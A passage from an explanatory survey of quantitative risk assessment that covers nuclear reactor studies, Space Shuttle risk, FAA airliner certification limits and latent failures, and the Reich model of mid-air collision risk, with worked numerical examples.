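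The beta factor is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. The Reactor Safety Study had to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, all fail to enter the reactor. It set a lower bound of 1 in a trillion by assuming independence, and an upper bound of 1 in a million by assuming that one rod failure in 100 affects all three. It then took the square root of their product, 1 in a billion, as its estimate. Averaging the bounds instead gives 5 in 10 million, 500 times the study's estimate. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind" and recommended giving only bounds in such cases.

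### Failure modes and human errors

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. For each one, the analyst lists the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure and any protection against it. An entry for the tank might read "outlet valve; closed after maintenance; no backup cooling; no alarm". FMEA is good for finding single failures that disable a whole system, but it can miss dangerous combinations because the analyst examines failures one at a time.

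An extended version ranks the entries by a "risk priority number", which Touzet and colleagues describe as combining ratings for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Analysts commonly multiply the ratings, which makes the result look more exact than it is, because a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4.

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of mistakes such as leaving the valve closed. The analyst starts with a basic error probability and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, time pressure or poor instructions. Suppose a technician forgets to reopen the valve once in 1,000 times and a colleague's check misses the mistake once in ten. Multiplying these probabilities gives the 0.0001 in the fault tree. If the colleague trusts the technician and misses half of the mistakes, the figure rises to 0.0005 and the backup cooling becomes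 almost five times as likely to fail.

Forgetting the valve is an error of omission. Errors of commission, in which someone does something wrong or unnecessary, are harder to list in advance. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) write in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that analysts do not usually model them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objects that nuclear risk assessments also assume far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. But people sometimes rescue a failing plant in ways that no analyst foresaw. Lewis and colleagues cited the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, and considered it a major reason an estimate might be too high that analysts do not give credit for such improvisation.

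### Bayesian networks and uncertain inputs

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause directly. Suppose one batch of lubricating oil in 100 is contaminated. Each pump has a 0.0005 chance of failing within ten hours with good oil and a 0.05 chance with bad oil. Averaged over all batches, each pump still fails about once in 1,000 times. But the chance that both fail is

(0.99 × 0.0005²) + (0.01 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.000025,

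which is 25 times the figure for independent pumps. The network also shows how to revise an estimate when news arrives. If pump A fails, the probability that the oil is bad rises from 1 to about 50 per cent, and the probability that pump B will fail rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 40.

With this method, a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 separate probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) names the computing load and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated figures from experts as the method's main limits.

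The inputs to all these calculations are uncertain, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how uncertain the result is. A computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the accident probability, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the answers shows the uncertainty in the result.

Such spreads are often so lopsided that it matters whether an analyst reports the median or the mean. NRC gives the example of a reactor whose frequency of core damage (serious damage to its fuel) probably lies between 1 and 100 in a million a year. The median is 10 in a million, but the mean is 27 in a million because the high values pull it up. The Reactor Safety Study reported medians, which some readers mistook for means, so they thought the estimated risk was lower than it was.

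Two identical pumps have the same unknown failure rate, so the computer should sample one value and use it for both. If the pumps' failure probability were as uncertain as the core damage frequency in the NRC's example, sampling separate values would make the mean probability of losing both pumps about one-seventh of the correct value.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he thought fault trees, more powerful computers and more operating data had made such an estimate possible. The study took three years and cost about four million dollars. His team used event trees to define thousands of possible accidents and fault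 trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, uncertain by a factor of five either way. Most core melts would kill no one soon afterwards. With 100 reactors running, an accident that quickly killed 1,000 or more people would happen once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would kill that many.

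Lewis and colleagues found the method sound and recommended that NRC use it more widely. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the uncertainty was larger than a factor of five. The data were often sparse, with probability distributions based on a few points. Rasmussen's team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. The reviewers also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little as the study claimed. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown.

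The nuclear industry conceded part of this in its reply. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, but also that its uncertainty range was too narrow by a factor of 13.

### Predicted and observed core damage

By 2014, three core-melt accidents had occurred worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues compared this rate, 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, with the predicted 1 in 20,000. The observed rate was four times the predicted rate overall, and ten times the predicted rate over the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

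Chance alone does not explain the three accidents well, though the number is small. At the predicted rate, 15,000 reactor-years would produce 0.75 core melts on average, and the probability of three or more would be about 4 per cent. At the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, the average would be 3.75, which fits the record. The comparison is rough because Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. Three reactors also melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents would raise the total to five.

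The causes of the accidents suggest that the study was roughly right about the risks it included and that the excess came from those it left out. Benjamin and colleagues classed only Fukushima as a known risk. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the study had not considered, and Chernobyl followed from errors of commission. Counting only known causes leaves one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's prediction, although a single accident is weak evidence.

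Practitioners reply that such comparisons misuse the record. In *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014), George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, compared the American record of one core-damage accident in 3,839 reactor-years with the average estimate for 61 current reactors, one in about 21,000. The recorded rate is more than five times higher, but it applies to today's reactors only if they are interchangeable with the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. After that accident, the NRC changed its rules on equipment, training and emergency planning. Apostolakis compared the mistake to calculating a modern US president's risk from four assassinations in 211 years. The result is 1.9 per cent a year, 48 times a firefighter's risk of dying at work. He and the NRC also insist that risk assessments are meant to inform decisions by setting out what could happen and how likely it seems on current knowledge,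 not to predict the future.

This reply is fair about old accidents, but it makes the estimates very hard to refute. If each accident leads to changes that make it irrelevant to the remaining reactors, no accident record can count against the current estimate. Near misses offer a partial check because they are more common, though analysts still need a model to judge how close each one came to an accident.

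Analysts can check accident estimates without waiting for accidents by comparing them across countries. Narukawa and colleagues found that the core-damage estimates for 11 Japanese reactors averaged about a tenth of those for American reactors of similar type and age, counting only accidents that begin inside the plant while it is running. Some were as low as the estimates for the newest American designs. One major safety addition since Fukushima might explain a factor of two of the difference. They suspect that much of the rest comes from failure data and modelling choices, and warn against reading the figures as direct measures of safety.

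### The Space Shuttle

NASA was discouraged when an early risk calculation gave the Apollo moon programme an unacceptably low chance of success. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency then relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident. Engineers put parts whose failure could destroy the Shuttle on a "critical items list", which didn't include how likely each part was to fail. Managers had to approve a waiver before the Shuttle could fly with these parts.

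Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Solid-fuel rockets had failed far more often than that, with 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

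Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's later risk model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate what the Shuttle's risk had actually been. Benjamin and colleagues report that the estimate for the first flight was 1 in 12. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and it fell significantly only after the losses of Challenger and Columbia. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, more debris struck the Shuttle and the total risk rose by about 80 per cent.

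The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is little help in judging quantitative risk assessment, since nobody had derived it from a full one. A better test compares the true risk with what a careful assessment would have found at the time. Benjamin and colleagues made this comparison by removing from the later model what engineers had learned from the two accidents. They estimated that just before Challenger's last flight, the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown. The missing risk came mainly from hot gas leaking past the booster seals, which destroyed Challenger, and foam striking the wing, which destroyed Columbia.

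### Ranking weaknesses

Risk figures are often more useful for comparing weaknesses than for stating the total risk. In the tank example, the closed valve accounts for 90 per cent of the chance that the backup cooling fails, the electricity supply for 9 per cent and the double pump breakdown for 1 per cent. Adding a third pump would therefore remove at most 1 per cent of the risk, while an alarm on the valve could remove most of it. The comparison would still hold if every cut set were five times as likely.

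The Reactor Safety Study found that the largest contributor to core melt in one reactor type was a problem with a check valve, which the operators of the affected reactors had addressed by the time of the Lewis review. The study also identified small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error as important, and Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The accident at Three Mile Island six months later involved all three.

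Lewis and colleagues advised against relying on absolute figures without adequate data. For the NRC, the absolute figures matter as well as the ranking, because regulators compare estimates with numerical limits, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. The tenfold gap between Japanese and American estimates is a reason for caution when a reactor meets such a limit by a small margin.

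The reliability of a ranking depends on how complete the underlying list of accidents is. Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove its list complete, though it thought a serious omission unlikely. Lewis and colleagues held that completeness is impossible in principle. The problem is worse when analysts cannot specify how a system might fail, which is why Jackson and colleagues consider the classical method a poor fit for large language models without major changes.

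Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin for unknown and underestimated risks, based on the history of similar systems. For early rockets of the Soviet Soyuz family, which were developed in great haste, the total risk was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas it was about three times the known risk, and for Delta, which reused proven technology, the two were almost equal. Such a margin can make the total more realistic, but engineers would still not know which part to fix.

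## How does aircraft certification classify hazards and limit failure rates?

Aviation regulators limit how often each dangerous failure of an airliner's systems may occur, and the limit is lower for failures with worse effects. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, compare the estimated risk of a whole reactor with a numerical limit. In the United States, the aviation limits support section 25.1309 of the airworthiness rules for large airliners, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised in August 2024. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), AC 25.1309-1B, sets out one acceptable way to comply. In the same revision, the FAA brought its rule closer to the European Union's because manufacturers had complained about having to prove the safety of one design twice.

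### Severity classes and their limits

A failure condition is the effect on an aircraft and its occupants of one or more failures. Engineers sort failure conditions into five classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a broken entertainment system | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000, for reference only |
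| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the pilots; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to do their tasks reliably, or serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The limits are approximate because data on how often parts fail are rarely precise. A calculated result can still pass at up to twice the limit for a major condition, or three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one.

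The rule for catastrophic conditions also requires that no single failure cause one, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers must assume that any part can break on any flight. A manufacturer therefore cannot justify leaving out a backup by showing that a part fails only once in ten billion hours. The FAA makes an exception where any experienced person would agree that a failure would not happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for this exception.

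Some equipment falls outside the scheme because nobody can calculate a meaningful probability for it. Emergency lighting and escape routes matter only in an evacuation, and evacuations vary too much to model. For this equipment the FAA prescribes design features or reliability tests instead.

### The origin of one in a billion

British regulators devised the figure in the 1960s while preparing to certify Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10 per cent of them. System failures on the new aircraft should therefore cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million hours.

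Adding up the probabilities of every possible catastrophe proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the figure. All three inputs are round numbers. The limit also applies to each condition separately, so an airliner with 1,000 catastrophic conditions, each at the limit, could have one catastrophe per million hours, ten times the total the British regulators intended to allow.

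The FAA also defines the limit in words: a catastrophic condition should not be expected to occur during the working life of all aircraft of one type. Suppose a manufacturer sells 5,000 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 450 million hours. A condition at the limit would have about a one-in-three chance of happening at least once. A hundred such conditions would cause about 45 catastrophes, so the fleet is safe only if most conditions are much less likely than the limit allows.

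### From functions to the finished aircraft

SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (ARP4761A, 2023), an industry standard, describes the process that the FAA's circular follows. A fictional airliner with thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing, illustrates the process.

The process starts with a functional hazard assessment, first for the whole aircraft and then for each system. Engineers describe each function and ask what would happen if it were lost or went wrong. They can do this before anyone has chosen the parts. If a thrust reverser fails to open on a long, dry runway, the effect might be minor. If it moves while a mechanic is working beside it, the effect could be hazardous. If it opens in flight and the pilots lose control, the effect is catastrophic.

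During the preliminary system safety assessment, engineers test a proposed design against these classes and divide the permitted risk among its parts. Suppose two locks hold the reverser shut, and it can open in flight only if both fail. One lock reports its failures to the pilots, but the other can break without anyone noticing. If the chance that the silent lock is already broken is 1 in 1,000, the reporting lock may fail no more than once in a million hours, because

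1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

In the system safety assessment, engineers check whether the completed design meets those requirements. They replace assumed failure rates with ones supported by evidence, draw the fault trees, and use tests to confirm the effects they predicted. Finally, the aircraft safety assessment combines the results for all systems, because two conditions that are each classified only as major, such as weaker brakes and a stuck thrust reverser, might together be catastrophic on a short runway.

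SAE's standard covers neither deliberate attacks nor aircraft already in service. Separate SAE standards deal with assessing the safety of aircraft in service.

### Average probability per flight hour

Engineers compare a failure condition's average probability per flight hour with its limit. This average is the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours flown. They usually calculate it by dividing the probability for one average flight by the length of that flight. They use failure rates for parts that are past their early faults and not yet worn out, and they assume a longer exposure time for failures that can stay hidden from one flight to the next.

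Averaging over a whole flight can hide a danger that exists for only a few minutes. Suppose a failure matters only during landing and has a probability of 5 in a billion per flight. On an aircraft whose average flight lasts ten hours, dividing by ten would give 0.5 in a billion, which is within the limit. For a condition that matters only in one phase of flight, however, the FAA requires engineers to divide by one hour, which gives 5 in a billion, so the design exceeds the limit.

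### Hidden failures and a worked example

A latent failure is one that stays unnoticed until someone checks for it or a second failure exposes it. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which announced that year's rule, acknowledged that weak standards for latent failures had contributed to some accidents and incidents. Before the rule, the FAA could certify an aircraft that might fly for months in a condition where one more failure would be catastrophic. An expert working group had recommended a consistent set of rules in May 2010, and the European Union had adopted them in January 2020.

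Manufacturers must now eliminate latent failures where practical, usually by adding a monitor that alerts the pilots. Where they cannot, they must shorten the time a failure can stay hidden, preferably with an automatic check such as a test at power-up. Scheduled inspections are a last resort, and airlines must carry out any that the safety assessment depends on.

Two numerical limits apply when two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight. The chance that the hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Once it is present, the chance of a further failure that causes the catastrophe must not exceed about 1 in 100,000 per hour.

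The circular's Appendix D applies these limits to a fault tree with seven minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the catastrophe. Each flight lasts 2.5 hours. The letter A marks a failure that happens during the flight, and L marks a latent one:

| Cut set | Failures in flight, chance per million | Latent failures, chance per million | Combined chance per billion flights |
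|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A001: 0.25 | L001: 4,000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | A002: 50 | L003: 10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | A004: 25 | L003: 10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | A004: 25 | L005: 10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | A002: 50; A005: 2.5 | None | 0.125 |
| 6 | A003: 1.625 | L004: 1 | 0.0016 |
| 7 | A002: 50 | L001: 4,000; L002: 500 | 0.1 |

Each probability is a failure rate multiplied by a time. Part L001, for example, fails 4 times in a million hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is broken just before a check is 0.004. (The FAA's table gives two of the rates as "1 x 106", a misprint for 1 in a million.)

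The probabilities of the cut sets add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 0.9 in a billion per hour, so the design meets the overall limit, but it fails the rules on latent failures in two places.

The first cut set exceeds the 1-in-1,000 limit because, just before each check, 1 aircraft in 250 is flying with L001 already broken. On those aircraft, a failure of A001 alone would cause a catastrophe. A001 fails at a rate of 1 in 10 million hours, a hundred times the overall limit. The average looks acceptable only because the other 249 in every 250 aircraft are much safer. Checking L001 every 250 hours would reduce the chance of a hidden failure to exactly the 1-in-1,000 limit.

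Part L003 rarely fails, but once it has, a failure of either A002 or A004 is enough to cause the catastrophe. Their combined failure rate is 3 in 100,000 per hour, three times the limit for a further failure. Checking L003 more often would not help, because the limit applies when L003 has already failed. The engineers would have to make A002 and A004 more reliable, add another layer of protection, or fit a monitor that detects when L003 fails.

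### Checking that failures are independent

These calculations assume that the failures in each cut set are independent. Engineers look for shared causes with three kinds of analysis:

- Zonal safety analysis goes through the aircraft area by area and looks at what is installed close together. It might show that the wires to both locks run past the same hydraulic pipe.
- Particular risk analysis considers outside events that could damage several systems at once, such as a fire, a lightning strike or a burst tyre. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so one encounter can damage both engines.
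- Common-mode analysis looks for shared mistakes and weaknesses in design, manufacture and maintenance. Both locks might contain springs from the same faulty batch.

The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. If one leaking pipe could disable both locks, the design breaks the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the leak is. This is stricter than the beta-factor method, which lets an analyst assign a probability to shared failures and accept them if the total probability is low enough.

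### Design errors and development assurance

A fault tree can include the rate at which locks wear out, but not the rate at which programmers misunderstand a requirement. For simple systems, engineers can find design errors by testing every case. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex systems, because they have too many states to test or even list. No practical amount of testing could show that software fails less than once in a billion hours.

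Manufacturers therefore rely on development assurance, which is evidence that they specified, built and checked a system with a rigour matched to the severity of its possible failures. The functional hazard assessment provides the severity, and the preliminary system safety assessment assigns a level from A to E to each piece of software and electronic hardware. For software, as Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* explains, that level determines the number and type of objectives under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software:

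| Level | Worst condition the software could cause | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision must be shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision must come out both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

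The objectives cover work such as reviewing requirements, tracing each one to the code and testing the result. The extra testing at level A can find mistakes that level B testing may miss. For example, the reverser should open only if the wheels are on the ground *and* the pilot has pulled the lever. Suppose a programmer writes "or" instead of "and". The reverser still opens when both conditions are true and stays shut when both are false. Those two tests satisfy the coverage requirement for level B because they produce both outcomes of the decision, but they don't reveal the mistake. At level A, testers must also vary one condition at a time. When they pull the lever with the wheels off the ground, the reverser opens, which reveals the error.

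The software levels do not represent failure rates. The permitted rate for a catastrophic condition is a hundred times lower than for a hazardous one, yet level A has only two more objectives than level B, although it requires more of the checking to be independent. The tests also cannot catch a requirement that was itself wrong. If the specification leaves out a third condition that it should have included, level A software can meet the specification perfectly and still behave incorrectly.

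### Pilots and mechanics

Human reliability methods used in nuclear power assign probabilities to mistakes, but the FAA does not consider this feasible for pilots or mechanics. Instead, specialists judge whether the crew can recognise a warning and respond in time without an excessive workload, using simulator or flight tests where needed. If so, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly. Otherwise, the manufacturer must change the task or the system.

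Assuming that pilots always react correctly avoids inventing an error rate for them, but it can understate the risk. Suppose a warning system brings the calculated risk of a catastrophe down to 1 in a billion per hour under this assumption. If the underlying failure happens once in 100,000 hours and one crew in 1,000 reacts wrongly, those mistakes add 10 in a billion per hour, and the true risk is eleven times the calculated one. The FAA does ask engineers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which assumptions about pilots' reactions played a part, Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document expected response times more clearly.

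### Why meeting the number is not enough

The FAA warns that meeting the one-in-a-billion figure "alone is not sufficient" if experience suggests that the failure can occur. The figure applies only to hazards that statistics can describe, and engineering judgement has to cover the rest. Manufacturers must also justify their assumptions and data, and add a margin for any they cannot check. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, had asked for clearer guidance on this for new technology.

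The choice of input data can determine whether a system meets the limit. The FAA circular lists probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification. For flight conditions that require a stall warning, it lists both an older figure of 1 in 100 flights and a figure from a more recent Dutch study of 4 in a million flights, which is 2,500 times lower. Suppose a stall warning system has an undetected failure on 1 flight in 10,000, and that missing a warning would be catastrophic. The older figure gives one catastrophe in a million flights, which is far above the limit, while the newer one gives 0.4 in a billion, which is below it.

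Another entry gives the rate of cargo fires as 35 per billion flight hours. Based on that rate alone, a fire protection system could fail in 1 of every 35 fires and still keep uncontrolled fires to one per billion hours. To prevent this, the FAA also requires any single failure that disables the protection to meet the limit for a major condition, about 1 in 100,000 per hour, even though most flights never need the system.

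### Does the safety record confirm the calculations?

Airliners are now very safe. They had eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, Careen's presentation for the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. The rate for all accidents, including non-fatal ones, was 1.32 per million flights. IATA's *People, Technology, and Standards Together will Drive Safety Improvements* reports that the fatal accident rate fell over a decade from one per 3.5 million flights to one per 5.6 million, though 394 people died in 2025.

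If the average flight lasts 2.5 hours, as in the FAA's example, eight fatal accidents in 2025 amount to about one per 12 million flight hours. That rate covers every cause, including weather and pilot error, yet it is close to what the British regulators allowed for system failures alone. The limits, taken together, therefore appear to have worked.

It is much weaker evidence about any individual estimate. If a condition occurred once in a billion flight hours on every airliner in the world, it would appear about once in ten years. On a type that flies a tenth of the world's airliner hours, it would appear about once a century. If the true rate on that type were ten times higher than the manufacturer calculated, a decade of service could easily pass without revealing the mistake.

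John Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that the calculations should not work. A billion-hour test would take 114,000 years, so engineers test parts separately and combine the results in a model. But tests never match real use perfectly. For example, engineers check whether an engine can survive a bird strike by firing freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, and experts still dispute the right number, type and speed of birds. Small mismatches hardly matter for a machine that may fail once in 1,000 hours, but when the limit is one failure in a billion hours, a single overlooked circumstance can add more risk than everything in the model.

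Downer explains the good record by arguing that confidence really comes from experience. Airliners fly so many hours that rare problems show up, investigators study each one thoroughly, and manufacturers change their designs slowly enough for the lessons to remain relevant. For instance, airliners have rounded windows because two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1954 after cracks started at the corners of their square windows. Pressure tests had missed this weakness. Manufacturers adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after decades of military use. On this view, regulators predict that a new airliner will be safe mainly because it closely resembles older ones that were safe.

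Downer's main exception is Concorde, the aircraft for which regulators devised the limits. Its shape, speed and materials were largely new to civil aviation. It made only about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, near Paris in 2000. At today's average rate, the chance of a fatal accident in that many flights would be below 1 per cent. The comparison fits Downer's argument that the methods work less well without a long service history, although a single crash is weak evidence and accidents were more common in Concorde's time.

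The FAA's position is closer to his than he suggests. It says that its figures are not accident-rate targets, and that it has kept them because service has shown the resulting level of safety to be acceptable. It also lets manufacturers use the service record of a similar system as evidence, in some cases without calculating a probability. After certification, it continues to assess risks that emerge in service. The National Academies reviewed its method for this in 2022, and an industry committee advised the FAA on its response to the review (COS Agreement ARC, *Recommendation Report*, 2024).

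The calculation in Appendix D finds two dangerous combinations that might never have occurred in service and shows which parts to change, so Downer goes too far when he writes that aviation experts "do not approach reliability through tests and models". Experience and analysis also inform each other, since accidents helped to bring about the rules on latent failures that the example applies. His stronger point is that a calculation cannot establish a failure rate of one in a billion without a record of similar aircraft to support it.

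A good safety record is reassuring only if the factory builds each aircraft properly. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 climbing away from Portland. Nobody died, and early reports indicated that workers had failed to fit the bolts that held the panel in place. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer sees this as a sign that Boeing's engineering culture had weakened. He also points out that regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but can never define "light modification" completely, so they depend on the manufacturer's judgement, including its willingness to forgo a profitable innovation.

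Other industries can copy aviation's fault trees and failure-rate limits more easily than they can match its flight hours. In 2011 there were only about 400 working power reactors, and their designs varied much more than those of airliners, so Downer doubts that reactor safety estimates deserve as much confidence. He also argues that nuclear experts who dismiss old accidents because reactors have since changed cannot count past accident-free years as evidence about today's reactors.

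## How is the risk of mid-air collision calculated?

Fault trees and failure-rate limits deal with failures inside an aircraft, but two aircraft that are working perfectly can still collide. Air traffic analysts therefore estimate how often aircraft come close to each other and how likely they are to collide when they do. Collisions are too rare for counting them to reveal a change in the risk. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate for jet airliners at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so that is one collision in nearly nine years.

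### The Reich model

Aircraft that share a route fly at different heights, normally at least 1,000 feet apart. Altimeters that measure air pressure become less accurate higher up, so in 1960 authorities doubled the minimum to 2,000 feet for aircraft above 29,000 feet. Fuel shortages in the 1970s gave them a reason to return to 1,000 feet and make better use of the airspace. Earlier attempts to do so had failed mainly because nobody had a clear way to assess the risk, according to the *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation.

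The Reich collision risk model, which the US National Bureau of Standards discussed in 1976 as one way to evaluate the change, filled this gap. In simplified form, it is

accidents per flight hour = n × P_y × P_z.

- The passing frequency, n, is how many times per flight hour an aircraft passes another on the same route, one level above or below.
- The lateral overlap probability, P_y, is the chance that the two are so closely in line that they overlap sideways.
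- The vertical overlap probability, P_z, is the chance that two aircraft assigned heights 1,000 feet apart are really at the same height.

ICAO's specification allows for 2.5 head-on passings per hour, a lateral overlap probability of 0.058 and a vertical overlap probability of 17 in a billion:

2.5 × 0.058 × 0.000000017 ≈ 0.0000000025,

or 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. This equals ICAO's target level of safety, meaning the risk it considers acceptable, for errors in how aircraft keep their height. The match is deliberate, because ICAO started from the target and worked back to the height-keeping accuracy that aircraft would need.

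A second, overall target of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours covers the loss of vertical separation from any cause, including mistakes by pilots and controllers. Both targets apply between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. Each covers a whole class of accident, whereas the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft systems applies to each failure condition separately. In *Aircraft ASE and RVSM Collision Risk Analyses*, a presentation for the FAA, Falk (2017) translates the overall target into about one fatal accident every 20 years over the continental United States. That means one collision every 40 years, because ICAO counts a collision as two accidents.

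### Checking the model against real flights

The vertical term is hard to check because, if an altimeter is wrong, the autopilot holds the wrong height and the transponder, the radio that answers radar, sends controllers the same incorrect reading. Regional monitoring agencies therefore measure aircraft heights independently. Falk's figures for the airspace off Alaska show average altimeter errors of 85 feet for the Boeing 747-400 and 29 feet in the opposite direction for the 777-300ER. The real gap between an aircraft of each type could average about 115 feet less than the assigned 1,000 feet.

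Errors of 1,000 feet are too rare to measure directly, so ICAO also limits smaller ones. Fewer than 2 in 1,000 errors may exceed 300 feet, and fewer than 3.5 in a million may exceed 500 feet.

Better navigation can make collisions more likely. Two aircraft that follow the middle of a route exactly will meet if one is at the wrong height, while less accurate ones might miss each other. Falk reports that the lateral overlap probability in the Pacific was 0.026 before the vertical separation minimum changed to 1,000 feet, and had risen to 0.150 by 2017.

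Most of the estimated risk comes from mistakes by pilots and controllers. When a mistake puts an aircraft at a level that belongs to other traffic, the vertical overlap probability rises from a few in a billion to, in the Pacific, 0.538. One estimate for that region gave 0.03 accidents per billion flight hours from height-keeping errors and 4.26 from operational mistakes, a total just within the overall target. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024) gave corresponding figures of 0.101 and 1.41 for 2023.

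Analysts learn of these mistakes mainly from reports by air traffic services, and they have few to work with. An ICAO meeting paper counts 25 reports of large height deviations in 2025 for the corridor between Europe and South America. A missing report can matter a great deal. With Falk's values for the Pacific, an aircraft that spends one hour at the wrong level adds

0.170 × 0.150 × 0.538 ≈ 0.014

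expected accidents. Spread over the region's 1.67 million annual flight hours, that is about 8 per billion, more than the entire target. The estimate is therefore only as good as the reporting, and the Australian agency assesses its region's reporting culture alongside the risk.

Air traffic services use these calculations as evidence in safety cases. European authorities wrote one before they reduced the vertical separation between aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004* (2004) used later measurements to argue that operations still met its criteria. Before African countries made the same change, the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR compared the expected risk with separate targets for risk from height-keeping errors and risk from all causes in *Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM* (2005).

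*Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry* finds that aircraft using satellite navigation to measure height could in theory fly 500 feet apart vertically and still narrowly meet the technical target. Meeting the target is not enough, though, because someone who jams the satellite signals could affect many aircraft at once, and existing collision-avoidance systems would also be an obstacle.

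### Simulated encounters and the risk ratio

The Reich model has no term for last-minute avoidance manoeuvres. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft by their transponders. It first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend. To select the direction, TCAS projects both aircraft forward in a straight line, allows five seconds for the pilot to respond, and picks whichever direction gives more vertical separation. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation.

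To test such a system, analysts need many more realistic encounters than they could safely fly, so they generate them with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near each other. Katz and colleagues describe models fitted to nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States. One Bayesian network generates the starting positions and speeds, and a second generates each later step from the one before. The networks preserve correlations in the data, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster.

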